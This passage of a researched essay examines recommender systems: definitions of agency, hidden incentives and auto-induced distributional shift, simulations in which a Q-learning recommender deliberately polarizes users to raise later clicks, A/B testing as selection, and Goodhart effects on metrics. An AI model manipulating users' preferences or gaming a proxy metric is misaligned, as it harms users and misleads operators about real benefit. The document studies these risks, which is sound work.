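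The equivalent on a news page would be to change the reward from a click to a minute of reading. LinUCB has stored only click estimates, so it would keep favouring the stories that drew clicks until it had received enough of the new rewards. This makes its control habitual. An editor who learned of the new aim could reorder the page at once.

Dung's profile still depends partly on a yes-or-no question, because a system without minimal goal-directedness scores zero on every other dimension and is not an agent. Dung holds that a system has goals if attributing them helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour, and that these goals are objective patterns in the behaviour and do not exist only relative to an observer. By this standard, a chess program has goals but a pocket calculator does not. A frozen click predictor is hard to place, because "it shows whatever gets the most clicks"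 describes it well soon after training but poorly within days, once the policy has gone out of date.

The ranking also depends on which dimensions are compared. Dung ranks one system above another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, the platform loop with its staff has more agency than the bandit loop. But the eight dimensions listed by MacDermott and colleagues include speed of adaptation, and the bandit adapts far faster. With speed included, neither system ranks above the other overall.

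*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) returns to defining agency by a single essential property, the ability to model the counterfactual outcomes of one's actions. On a generous reading, both LinUCB and its frozen copy have this ability, because they estimate the click probability of every article they do not show. The frozen copy would keep making the same estimates even after users' click patterns reversed.

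### Verdicts by definition and boundary

| Account | Frozen policy alone | Bandit loop | Platform loop with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | generally no | yes | yes |
| Dretske | yes, if it learned its responses | yes | yes |
| Butlin | no after bandit training; yes after full reinforcement learning | no, in the textbook case | yes, for effects that appear during a test |
| Abel and colleagues | depends on what counts as adaptation | depends on whether the learner and the reward are inside the boundary | depends on whether the staff are part of the system |
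| Dung | minimal at most | minimal | high on most dimensions, because of the staff |

The disagreement over frozen policies is mostly about the word "agent". Kenton and colleagues use it for a system that can still adapt, so they would generally deny that a frozen product of full reinforcement learning is an agent. Butlin uses it for a system with a certain history, and would call the same policy an agent. Both would expect the policy to keep following the same rule after the clicks reversed. *Generative models of living development* recommends keeping the engineering sense of "agent" separate from stricter senses because they serve different purposes, which would settle this case.

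Where to draw the boundary matters in practice. If users switch to clicking a different option on a Friday night, a bandit loop with a short memory can adapt before Saturday morning, while the platform loop may not respond until its staff return on Monday. Even if both loops are called agents, it is still necessary to know which parts of them adapt.

The disagreement over whether the bandit loop is an agent is also partly about what the word means, but the two accounts emphasize different predictions. The loop is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would respond if today's clicks reversed. The textbook version is not an agent by Butlin's test, because it would not respond if only the later effects of its choices changed. Both predictions can be true of the same system, and neither can be inferred just from calling it an "agent".

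Kenton and colleagues' method can cover both kinds of change if the model includes the reader's later opinions as a variable. They use it to examine a proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, which was meant to remove any incentive to change users' opinions. If engineers fit the predictions to past user data, the predictions reflect how people reacted to what they saw, so the recommender's policy would change if recommendations affected people's opinions differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, under this interpretation, the recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way, although their opinions are not part of its reward.

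## Whether a system that seeks only immediate reward can come to change its users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that click-maximizing recommenders already change their users. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he claims that a recommender gets more clicks if it learns to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it only shows people what they already like. He argues that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks would learn to make its users more extreme. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

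Russell is a little more guarded in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). He says the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that the social media companies hold the data that could confirm it.

Russell's argument requires a learner that counts later rewards when it evaluates earlier choices. A bandit learner counts only the immediate reward of each choice. If a February of angry headlines makes a reader easier to please in March, the learner doesn't credit those headlines for the change.

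Other critics doubt the size of the effect. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes. But zdgroff expects that, for current algorithms, any gain from changing people would be too small to distinguish from noise, and far smaller than the gain from matching their present tastes. A commenter named reallyeli suggests a simpler explanation, in which people click on extreme content, the algorithm therefore shows them more of it, and they become more extreme as a by-product. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed several widely read arguments that recommenders harm people and found them unconvincing. Shah remains agnostic about whether there is a major problem, and adds that recommenders do not make deliberate plans.

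### Influence, incentive and pursuit

A recommender can influence its users without gaining anything by it. It can also stand to gain and never learn to take advantage. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give definitions that keep these cases apart:

- An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance.
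- The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

The concern is *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which a system's outputs change its own future inputs. On a news page, the mix of visitors can change, as when inflammatory stories attract partisans and drive moderates away, or the same visitors' tastes can change. Neither change is bad in itself. An effective collision alarm also changes its own inputs, because it helps drivers crash less often. Russell similarly notes that reading the *Financial Times* or going to university changes people, and says that moral philosophy has no good test for which changes are acceptable.

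Suppose that 6% of readers click on an angry opinion piece and 5% on an explainer, and that each opinion piece makes a reader a little keener on the next. A bandit shows the opinion piece because it gets more clicks, and its readers' tastes change as a result. But it would have made the same choice if opinion pieces had no lasting effect, so it changes its readers without pursuing that change, as in reallyeli's story.

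Now suppose the two rates are swapped, and that twenty opinion pieces would raise a reader's click rate on them from 5% to 9%. The incentive to show opinion pieces is present, but a myopic learner compares only the current rates, 5% and 6%, and shows the explainer. If a system showed the opinion piece here, that would be evidence of pursuit. reallyeli proposed a test of the same form, in which the algorithm chooses between an item that people are likely to click and one that gets fewer clicks but polarizes those who do click.

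Myopia gives less protection than this example suggests, because a myopic learner can still exploit a change that it did not cause. Suppose a few readers see a run of opinion pieces by chance, or because a friend sent them, and their click rate on such pieces rises to 7%. If the context includes click history, the policy will start showing these readers opinion pieces, which strengthens their new preference. This can make an accidental change permanent, even though the learner never shows articles that would get fewer immediate clicks in order to change a reader.

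### A game against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues wanted a test so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed would pursue it. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. In their version, the program plays each round against its own previous action. Its reward is

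$$r_t = \mathbf{1}\{a_{t-1} = \text{cooperate}\} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t = \text{cooperate}\} - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which gives four possible results:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a whole point. A program that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. But whatever happened last round, defecting scores half a point more in the current one, so a properly myopic learner should defect, and one that mostly cooperates fails the test. The name "cooperate" is misleadingly pleasant here, because it corresponds to giving up a click today to make a reader more profitable tomorrow.

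The basic learner in the experiment was REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely when good rewards follow it. The researchers set its discount factor to zero, so it counted only immediate reward. Its policy was a single number, the probability of defecting, and it could not observe what it had done in the previous round. It learned to defect and passed the test.

Then they added an *outer loop*, a slower process that selects among learners by their results. Their outer loop was *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel. After every interval of $T$ rounds, it ranks the copies, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still myopic, and the outer loop ranked learners only by their reward in the last round of the interval. Even so, learners in large populations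 with short intervals often ended up cooperating.

The arithmetic shows how this can happen without any program looking ahead. A learner that defects with probability $p$ in every round has an average reward of

$$(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{p}{2}.$$

Within a single round, defecting always adds half a point, and the inner learner can detect only that gain. The outer loop compares whole learners, and those that defect less score higher on average because they benefit from their own earlier cooperation. The outer loop can pick up this difference from a single round, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round.

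Krueger and colleagues work through the extreme case of $T = 1$ with five programs that all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting, scores 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over one of the others. In the next round the new copy scores 1/2, because the program it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector scores −1/2, because it had defected the round before. One round later both defectors score −1/2 and the three cooperators still score 0, so selection begins to remove the defectors.

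A longer time horizon can have the same effect. When an outer loop that added up the rewards of the last $T$ rounds replaced population-based training, cooperation appeared only for $T$ greater than 1. In a separate prediction task, a learner could accept a larger error now to make the next round's target easier to predict. Ordinary training again passed, but population-based training often failed.

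The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the game, so each one inherits the consequences of another's last move. A learner that cooperates then gives up half a point to help a rival, and selection works against it. In most settings, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, but with ten learners and $T = 1$, cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

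### A myopic learner that failed without an outer loop

Q-learning failed the test even without an outer loop. The learner had a discount factor of zero and used epsilon-greedy exploration at 10%, which in this game amounts to keeping a running average of the reward for each action. It cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail.

The cause is a biased comparison. If the learner's previous action were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But an epsilon-greedy learner mostly repeats its last action, so most of its records for each action come from rounds that followed the same action. During a cooperative period, the occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting until the learner switches. After one good round, its previous action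 is also a defection, so the average for defecting falls and it switches back. In the failed runs, both averages hovered around −0.07.

This result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs that includes those five, the learner failed in 10. It failed only when the researchers started it in the cooperative state and gave it one artificial memory of a bad defection. Without that start, it always learned to defect. But where the failure occurred, it was still present after 50,000 rounds.

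Many simple bandits keep averages of this kind, so they can fail in the same way. A system can correct this error if it logs the probability with which it chose each action. Inverse propensity scoring then counts a random defection that had a 5% chance twenty times, and such defections are the rounds that show what defecting earns after cooperation. With these weights, defecting correctly comes out half a point ahead on average. MSN's system recorded the probabilities, but a page that simply divides clicks by showings for each article does not correct the error.

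### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article the current user will click and picks one for the top position. Showing article type $\hat y$ to user type $x$ changes that type's loyalty to the site, $g_x$, and its interest in the article, $W_{x,\hat y}$:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + 0.003.$$

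The program then rescales the interests to keep their overall size constant. Loyal types visit more often, and people come to like what they see. The second rule is based on the *illusory truth effect*, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before.

Users therefore change under any recommender, by construction, and after a few hundred steps a single type usually makes up almost all of the audience. The experiment tested whether an outer loop makes the change larger. The team ran 20 trials of population-based training, with 20 learners and selection on accuracy every ten steps, and matched them with trials without selection.

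Selection made the recommenders more accurate and quicker to learn. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. Better recommenders might have more influence anyway, so the researchers compared the two groups at equal accuracy. The audience and its interests changed less with selection than with ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. The threshold is specific to this toy site and shouldn't be applied to real ones. Accuracy and change also reinforce each other here, since an audience of one type is easy to predict.

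Context swapping did not work in this setting. It barely affected how much users changed under selection, and without selection it mainly interfered with learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit the task, because the copies of the site develop different audiences and a policy that fits one audience fits another badly. Their main result also depends on starting with a fairly even mix of users and on the audience changing faster than individual tastes do.

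### A/B testing as an outer loop

Like population-based training, an A/B testing platform runs several versions, compares their results and keeps the best. Gilbert and colleagues say that companies' strategic deployment of algorithms can be viewed as "human-driven RL", whether or not the algorithms themselves use reinforcement learning. The essay *Recommendations are a game* similarly treats recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem with slow, batched updates. Krueger and colleagues did not experiment with A/B tests, so the claim that such tests could reveal the same incentives is an inference. For it to hold, versions must differ in how they change users, and each version must benefit from the changes it causes. Those changes must also affect the metric before the test ends, and the company must keep the winning version.

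Take two versions of a myopic bandit. Version A gets clicks on 5% of page views every day. Version B is slightly worse at matching readers' current interests and starts at 4.95%, but its selections build a habit that raises its click rate by 0.02 percentage points a day. Nobody designed B to do this. It might differ from A only in how much weight it gives to reading history. The average click rates would be:

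| Test | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, assigned by user | 5.00% | 4.97% |
| 14 days, assigned by user | 5.00% | 5.08% |
| 14 days, assigned by visit | 5.07% | 5.02% |

A short test picks A, which better predicts people as they are. After six days the two versions are tied, and a two-week test picks B, although neither bandit credits its choices for later clicks. If the company then makes B the baseline, it has selected for changing its readers. The platform would supply the sensitivity to later effects that Butlin found missing from the bandit itself.

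The last row shows why the unit of randomization matters. If the site picks a version at random for each visit, every reader sees both. B still builds the habit, at half the speed, but half of the benefit is credited to A, and A wins the test. Assignment by visit works like context swapping, with readers in place of copies of the game. It would hide the incentive in this example, as swapping did in the simple tests. But platforms normally assign by user, so a version's score includes the later effects of how it changes its users.

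Netflix has run a test that meets several of these conditions. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. A control group kept the old version of the recommender throughout, while other subscribers received Netflix's updates. These were routine changes to training and model design, meant to extract more precise signals from existing data. Each subscriber therefore stayed in the same group for two months, far beyond the six-day break-even point in the example. The experiment does not show that any of the updates won by changing people's tastes.

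One reason to expect the effect to be weak is that most tests are short, and a change in someone's politics or taste may take longer to appear in a click rate. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a field experiment on a platform for one-off shifts, shows how slow such effects can be. The platform changed which job listings it recommended to workers as favourites. Within a month the recommendations had clearly shifted towards active listings, but there was no detectable rise in the number of jobs filled. A simulation suggested that the benefits build up through workers' lists of favourites and had still not levelled off after 200 rounds. An A/B test would not measure benefits that arrive after it ends.

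Selection by A/B test is also slower and less precise than selection by population-based training. Cooperation in the simple game needed short intervals and large populations. A product team may compare only two or three versions at a time and, at Bing's average of 42 days per test, can complete about nine consecutive tests a year. Population-based training copies a learner's weights, so it can directly preserve any settings that happen to change users. A product team more often selects a design, and the learner keeps updating its weights from new clicks. Small gains are also hard to detect. Reliably detecting the difference between 5.00% and 5.08% takes about 1.2 million page views in each group, or more if the same people account for many of them, which is easy for Netflix but out of reach for a local newspaper.

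Staff can also refuse to ship a version, but the test result would be the same 1.6% gain in clicks whether the new version predicts readers better or has changed them. Krueger and colleagues point out that metrics in general specify the end and leave the means open.

### Recommenders trained for long-run reward

A two-week test in effect adds up rewards for two weeks and ignores everything later. Companies can also build a longer horizon directly into the learner. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), training recommenders for long-term engagement is a growing trend, with notable work from YouTube and Meta. Simulations of such systems clearly show the incentive to change users.

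In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a program that makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In their model, seeing content from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on content from their own. They drew on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, but they stress that the model is heavily simplified.

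A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing this user a right-wing item instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, so a myopic learner would have no reason to do it. But suppose that eight right-wing items would raise the left-wing click rate to 75%, the highest the simulation allows. Showing them would lose 2.4 expected clicks, and each left-wing item afterwards would gain an extra 0.35, so the program would make up the loss within seven more recommendations.

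The Q-learning program learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist items for roughly the first quarter of the sequence, which revealed the users' leanings. Then it showed mainly right-wing items. By the second half, these users were more partisan, and it showed them left-wing items. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It followed the preferences of centrists, whom its choices did not polarize. The same pattern appeared with simulated users the program had not been trained on.

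Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different choice from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This formalizes the question reallyeli asked about real platforms. Showing right-wing items to left-wing users clearly meets the definition, because there would be no reason to do it without the later effect on their preferences.

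They also ran a crude bandit-like baseline, which recommends at random for the first ten turns and then sticks with the source that has earned the most clicks. It collected about as much reward as the Q-learner. They take this as evidence that much safer policies can do nearly as well. But about a third of the random recommendations would come from the opposing side, so the baseline also polarizes partisan users somewhat. It then benefits from this accidental change without having learned to cause it.

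Carroll, Russell and colleagues compare a myopic recommender with one trained for long-run engagement on the same simulated users. In their model, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and people drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users in two regions of the circle choose less randomly, which makes them easier to serve. The long-run recommender drove users strongly into one of these regions. The myopic one pushed them the same way, but much less.

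To judge the changes, the researchers also calculated how well the chosen items would have suited each user's original preferences, and the preferences that the user would have developed with random recommendations:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
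| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-run training raised engagement by 31%, but judged by their original preferences, users would have got no value from the items they ended up choosing. The penalty, which adds the other two measures to the training objective, reversed the ranking but lowered the long-run recommender's engagement by 30%. The myopic recommender shows that a system can change its users without being rewarded for it, because users adapt to what they expect to see.

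These numbers are weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a real site. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-run learner would act on its incentive to change users, and they note that not all real settings are like this. Users in both simulations also keep coming back whatever they see. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who consume less content because they know it affects them, and find that this can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions. If enough people did this on a real platform, a version that shifted their opinions too much would lose its A/B test.

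### Field evidence

Experiments on real users clearly show that recommenders influence what people choose. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix divided users into eight groups of about a million and, for five weeks, showed each group more titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of others. The experiment measured how this affected what people watched, but not whether their tastes stayed different afterwards. It bears on the outer-loop argument because the changes in exposure were comparable to those in Netflix's routine tests of its algorithms. Versions in ordinary A/B tests can therefore differ noticeably in what they show people.

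A second field experiment comes closer to showing lasting change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a temporary campaign to promote a social good on a content platform. The campaign altered what people engaged with, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender, not only to persuasion or novelty, partly because the mix of categories in users' feeds had shifted.

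This could happen even with a recommender that sought only immediate reward. People's behaviour changed for an outside reason, and a system that learns from recent clicks sustained the change, much as in the example of the readers who saw a run of opinion pieces. It is less clear that anyone's preferences changed, because the campaign may have uncovered interests that people already had. The researchers suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to find hidden preferences.

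None of these experiments tests Russell's stronger claim, that a deployed recommender has learned to give up clicks now to make its users more predictable later. The studies that show learners doing this are simulations designed to allow it. On present evidence, reallyeli's simpler explanation can account for what researchers have seen on real platforms.

The forum post by zdgroff proposes exposing one group of people to a recommender, withholding it from a second group, and then placing both in the same environment to see whether the first has become more predictable. A company could do nearly the same with its existing tools by moving both groups of a finished A/B test to a single version. That version would have to use a feed that ignores personal history, at least for a while. Otherwise the recommender would keep treating the two groups differently because of their past clicks, and the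 company could mistake differences in its records for changes in the people.

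## Where optimizing the metric stops serving the goal

A recommender can fail its readers without changing them. If a news page exists to give people articles worth reading and its bandit learns from clicks, clicks can rise while worthwhile reading falls, even among visitors who come once and never return. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link to a goal:

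- *Regressional.* An imperfect proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a large error.
- *Extremal.* Selection leads into a region where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. If a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, its readings are a poor guide to storm damage, however well they track damage on ordinary days.
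- *Causal.* Someone raises the metric by a route that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters test scores produces higher scores, but the pupils have learned nothing more.
- *Adversarial.* Other agents respond to the metric in pursuit of their own goals. In a possibly legendary story from colonial India, British officials paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The types often occur together, and a bandit or a testing platform can run into all four.

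### A bandit trained on clicks

Suppose 10% of the people who see article A click on it, and 20% of those finish it. Only 6% of the people who see article B click on it, but 60% of those finish it. In 100 views, A yields 10 clicks and 2 finished reads, while B yields 6 clicks and 3.6 finished reads. A bandit trained on clicks settles on A, so the site gets 44% fewer finished reads than it would from showing B.

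More traffic only strengthens the bandit's evidence for A. If the bandit explores less and less over time, its regret per view, counted in clicks, falls towards zero, so by that measure it performs almost perfectly. The problem is the choice of reward. Clicks depend partly on things unrelated to finishing, such as a teasing headline, so selecting for clicks also selects for those things. This effect is regressional, but it becomes causal if an editor starts rewriting headlines to tease.

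The site could reward finished reads instead. These are rarer than clicks, so the bandit would need about 2.3 times as many views to tell the two articles apart with the same confidence. The reward would also arrive later, and for a long article it might miss a ten-minute deadline like MSN's. Finishing is still a proxy, since short articles are easier to finish than long ones.

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta et al., 2017) describes a case at Microsoft. The Xbox team tested new images and messages for products on sale, hoping to raise revenue. Small changes greatly increased the number of people who clicked through to the sale, but in some tests revenue did not rise, even though there were enough users to detect an increase.

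A reward can also fail because it covers too short a period. Microsoft's Edge browser shows a list of frequently visited sites on each new tab. In a four-week test, Microsoft prompted people whose list was empty to add a site, and clicks on the listed sites rose by 2.07%. Dmitriev and colleagues found the increase only during the visit when the prompt appeared, not in later visits. A bandit that credited the prompt with clicks from the same visit would have learned to show more prompts, although they had no detectable lasting benefit.

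### Picking winners from noisy tests

Even when the metric is the right one, an A/B test measures it with noise, because chance decides which users land in which group. Suppose that the true effects of a company's ideas follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%. Measurement adds normal noise, also centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2%. One variant shows a gain of 0.5%. That is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, so it passes the usual significance test. Its expected true effect is only 0.1%:

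$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \hat\theta] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,\hat\theta = \frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \times 0.5\% = 0.1\%$$

Here $\theta$ is the true effect, $\hat\theta$ the measured one, $\tau$ the standard deviation of true effects and $\sigma$ that of the noise. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls each result towards the average effect, which is zero in this case. The pull is stronger when the noise is large compared with the true effects.

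The answer is so low because a result of 0.5% is far more likely to come from a small true effect plus noise than from a true effect of 0.5% with no noise. A true effect of 0.5% is five standard deviations from the average and almost never occurs. A true effect of 0.1% is common, and the remaining 0.4% would be noise of two standard deviations, which happens now and then. There is even a 13% chance that the true effect is negative.

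This overestimation of selected results is called the *winner's curse*. It is a regressional effect, with the measured gain as the proxy and the true gain as the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this type as the easiest to beat and recommends "just use Bayes", which is what the shrinkage formula does.

The winner's curse distorts estimates of a gain's size more than the choice of variant. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes how far a chosen variant's estimate lies above its true value from how much the company loses by not launching the best variant. If all tests are equally noisy, shrinkage multiplies every result by the same fraction, so the same variant still ranks first. If some tests are noisier than others, the order can change. A gain of 0.3% from a larger test, with noise of 0.1%, shrinks to 0.15%, which makes that variant a better choice than the one with the 0.5% gain.

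*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested such corrections on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Shrinking all the results by the same rule reduced the average error in predicting the repeat by 12%, but it shrank the biggest winners too much, because a few changes have large effects. A version that shrinks extreme results less reduced the error by 21%. Its formula would shrink the 0.5% gain above to about 0.3% instead of 0.1%, so the right correction depends on how common large effects are.

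A bandit can also overestimate the option that looks best. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) notes that such overestimates are common and finds that shrinkage makes repeated decisions more robust. A running bandit corrects some of these errors itself, because it keeps showing an overrated option and so collects evidence against it.

A company can correct the winner's curse by repeating the test, as Bing does with its successful experiments. The noise in the second run is independent of the noise in the first, so the variant that showed 0.5% would be expected to show 0.1%. In one Bing experiment, an important measure of user satisfaction rose with a p-value of 0.029, meaning that a change with no effect would produce a difference at least that large 2.9% of the time. Bing repeated the experiment with twice the traffic and found no significant change. Mudd and colleagues consider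 large-scale replication too expensive, so they prefer a formula.

The site counted clicks, which were the wrong thing to measure, so replication would not correct the bandit's choice of article A. The first count was accurate, and another million views would again show click rates of 10% and 6%.

### The Bing ranking bug

Metrics on a testing platform can rise when the product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in a Bing experiment gave one group of users very poor search results, and that distinct queries per user went up by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. A platform that kept every change that raised queries and revenue would have kept the bug, and Bing's executives judged the company's long-term progress partly by its share of all searches and its revenue per search.

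Bing users who did not find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant next to such poor results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. They point out that Bing would make its results worse on purpose if short-term figures were a reliable guide to its long-term goals.

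They then worked out which part of query share an experiment should try to raise. Query share is the number of distinct queries on Bing in a month, divided by the number on all search engines. Bing could easily measure only its own queries, which are the product of three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

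A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The three factors need different treatment:

- *Users per month* cannot show an effect in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many users go into each group.
- *Queries per session* is ambiguous. A rise may mean that people are struggling, but a fall may mean either that they found the answer quickly or that they gave up. Fewer queries are better only if people complete their tasks.
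- *Sessions per user* should go up, since satisfied people come back more often. Bing made it a key component of its OEC.

Suppose a bug in Bing lowers sessions per user from 10 a month to 9.8 and raises queries per session from 2 to 2.25. Queries per user rise from 20 a month to about 22, a gain of 10%, even though people are using Bing less often. An analyst can see the drop by looking at sessions per user and queries per session separately.

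Kohavi and colleagues do not give the change in sessions per user for the ranking bug, so the claim that it would have driven people away is an inference. Another of their cases supports it, because three months after a different bug gave users a very bad experience, the affected group had still not fully returned to its earlier level.

A longer test makes most metrics more precise because it includes more users, but it helps the new metric, sessions per user, much less. The number of sessions varies more and more between people as a test goes on, even relative to its rising average. At Bing this cancelled out almost all the benefit of the extra users over 31 days, so a more precise answer requires more users per day. Sessions per user is also still a proxy, since someone who gives up and tries again an hour later is counted as having two sessions.

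The ranking bug is a causal Goodhart effect. A better search engine normally attracts more use, and therefore more queries, but the bug increased queries by making the search engine worse.

In one test, MSN changed a mail button on its home page to open a desktop program instead of the Outlook.com website. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%, but measures of retention and satisfaction did not change significantly. The increase in clicks on the mail button shrank rapidly from day to day. Dmitriev and colleagues believe that people were confused and kept clicking in the hope that the button would do what it used to. Microsoft stopped the test early.

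### Unusual cases and heavy tails

Extremal effects arise when a loop moves beyond the cases in which people checked the metric. Suppose that the true benefit of sending someone $n$ reminder e-mails a week is $n - 0.1n^2$. A team that has tried one, two and three e-mails sees the benefit rise from 0.9 to 2.1 and fits a straight line, which predicts a benefit of 6.3 from ten e-mails. But the true benefit peaks at five e-mails and falls to zero at ten.

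A test of the tenth e-mail would reveal the problem if it measured the benefit itself, but a proxy such as the number of e-mails opened might still be rising. A bandit that chooses from an editor's list has little room to go this far. Staff using an A/B testing platform can go much further, because they can always propose a little more of whatever won the last test.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how hard one can select on a metric before doing so harms the goal. In its simple model, the metric is the goal plus a gap that is independent of the goal, $M = G + \xi$. The selection rule keeps only the options that score above a threshold, and the threshold is then raised. The outcome depends on the *tail* of the gap's distribution, meaning how quickly large gaps become rare.

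Take two options, one with a goal value of 1 and the other with 0. To reach a score of $m$, the good option needs a gap of at least $m-1$ and the bad one a gap of at least $m$. The good option therefore has an advantage, but how it changes as the threshold rises depends on the distribution:

| Distribution of the gap | The good option's advantage as the threshold rises | Average goal among the options kept |
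|---|---|---|
| Normal | grows without limit | keeps rising |
| Exponential | stays the same | rises, then levels off |
| Power law | shrinks towards nothing | rises, then falls |

In a power law, extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of a gap larger than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-2.5}$. At a threshold of 2, the good option is 5.7 times as likely to pass as the bad one. That ratio falls to 1.3 at a threshold of 10 and 1.03 at 100. Options pass at 100 almost entirely because of their gaps, and their goal values are hardly better than those of options picked at random, so the site would have done better with a lower threshold.

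In this model, the average goal value falls to that of a random choice, but no further. Selection can do worse than random if the gap is related to the goal, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the assumption of independence. In one of its examples, large gaps go with low goal values, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. In that example, the goal falls faster under a power law with a thinner tail, so the thickness of the tail is no longer enough to predict how selection affects the goal.

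For a normal goal and a normal gap, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that under hard selection the average goal approaches this fraction of the threshold:

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

Here $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ that of the gap, and $c$ their covariance. With $c = 0$ and the figures from the A/B test above, the fraction is 0.01/0.05, or one fifth, as in the shrinkage formula. They call such cases "benign" because the goal keeps rising, although the metric becomes less and less useful for identifying the best of the top options. Their result assumes that the goal varies more than the gap. If the gap varies more and has a strong negative correlation with the goal, the fraction can become negative even with normal distributions. With the same variances and a correlation of −0.75, it is −1/4, so a higher metric predicts a lower goal.

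In an ordinary A/B test, the noise is averaged over many users, so it is usually close to normally distributed and rarely produces very large errors. The gap between a metric and its purpose may have a much heavier tail. Most changes to a mature product have small effects, but an occasional bug moves a metric by 10% or 30%, so bugs cause a disproportionate share of the most extreme results. In one test of the Windows Store, views of one type of page rose by 10% because the pages were blank and people kept reopening them.

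Dmitriev and colleagues cite Twyman's law, which holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Microsoft's platform can automatically stop experiments whose metrics move unexpectedly far in either direction. Such a rule could also stop a real improvement, since Bing's long ad headlines, which raised revenue by 12%, looked like a bug at first. It is not yet known whether the gaps between metric and goal in real products follow power laws, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of real applications.

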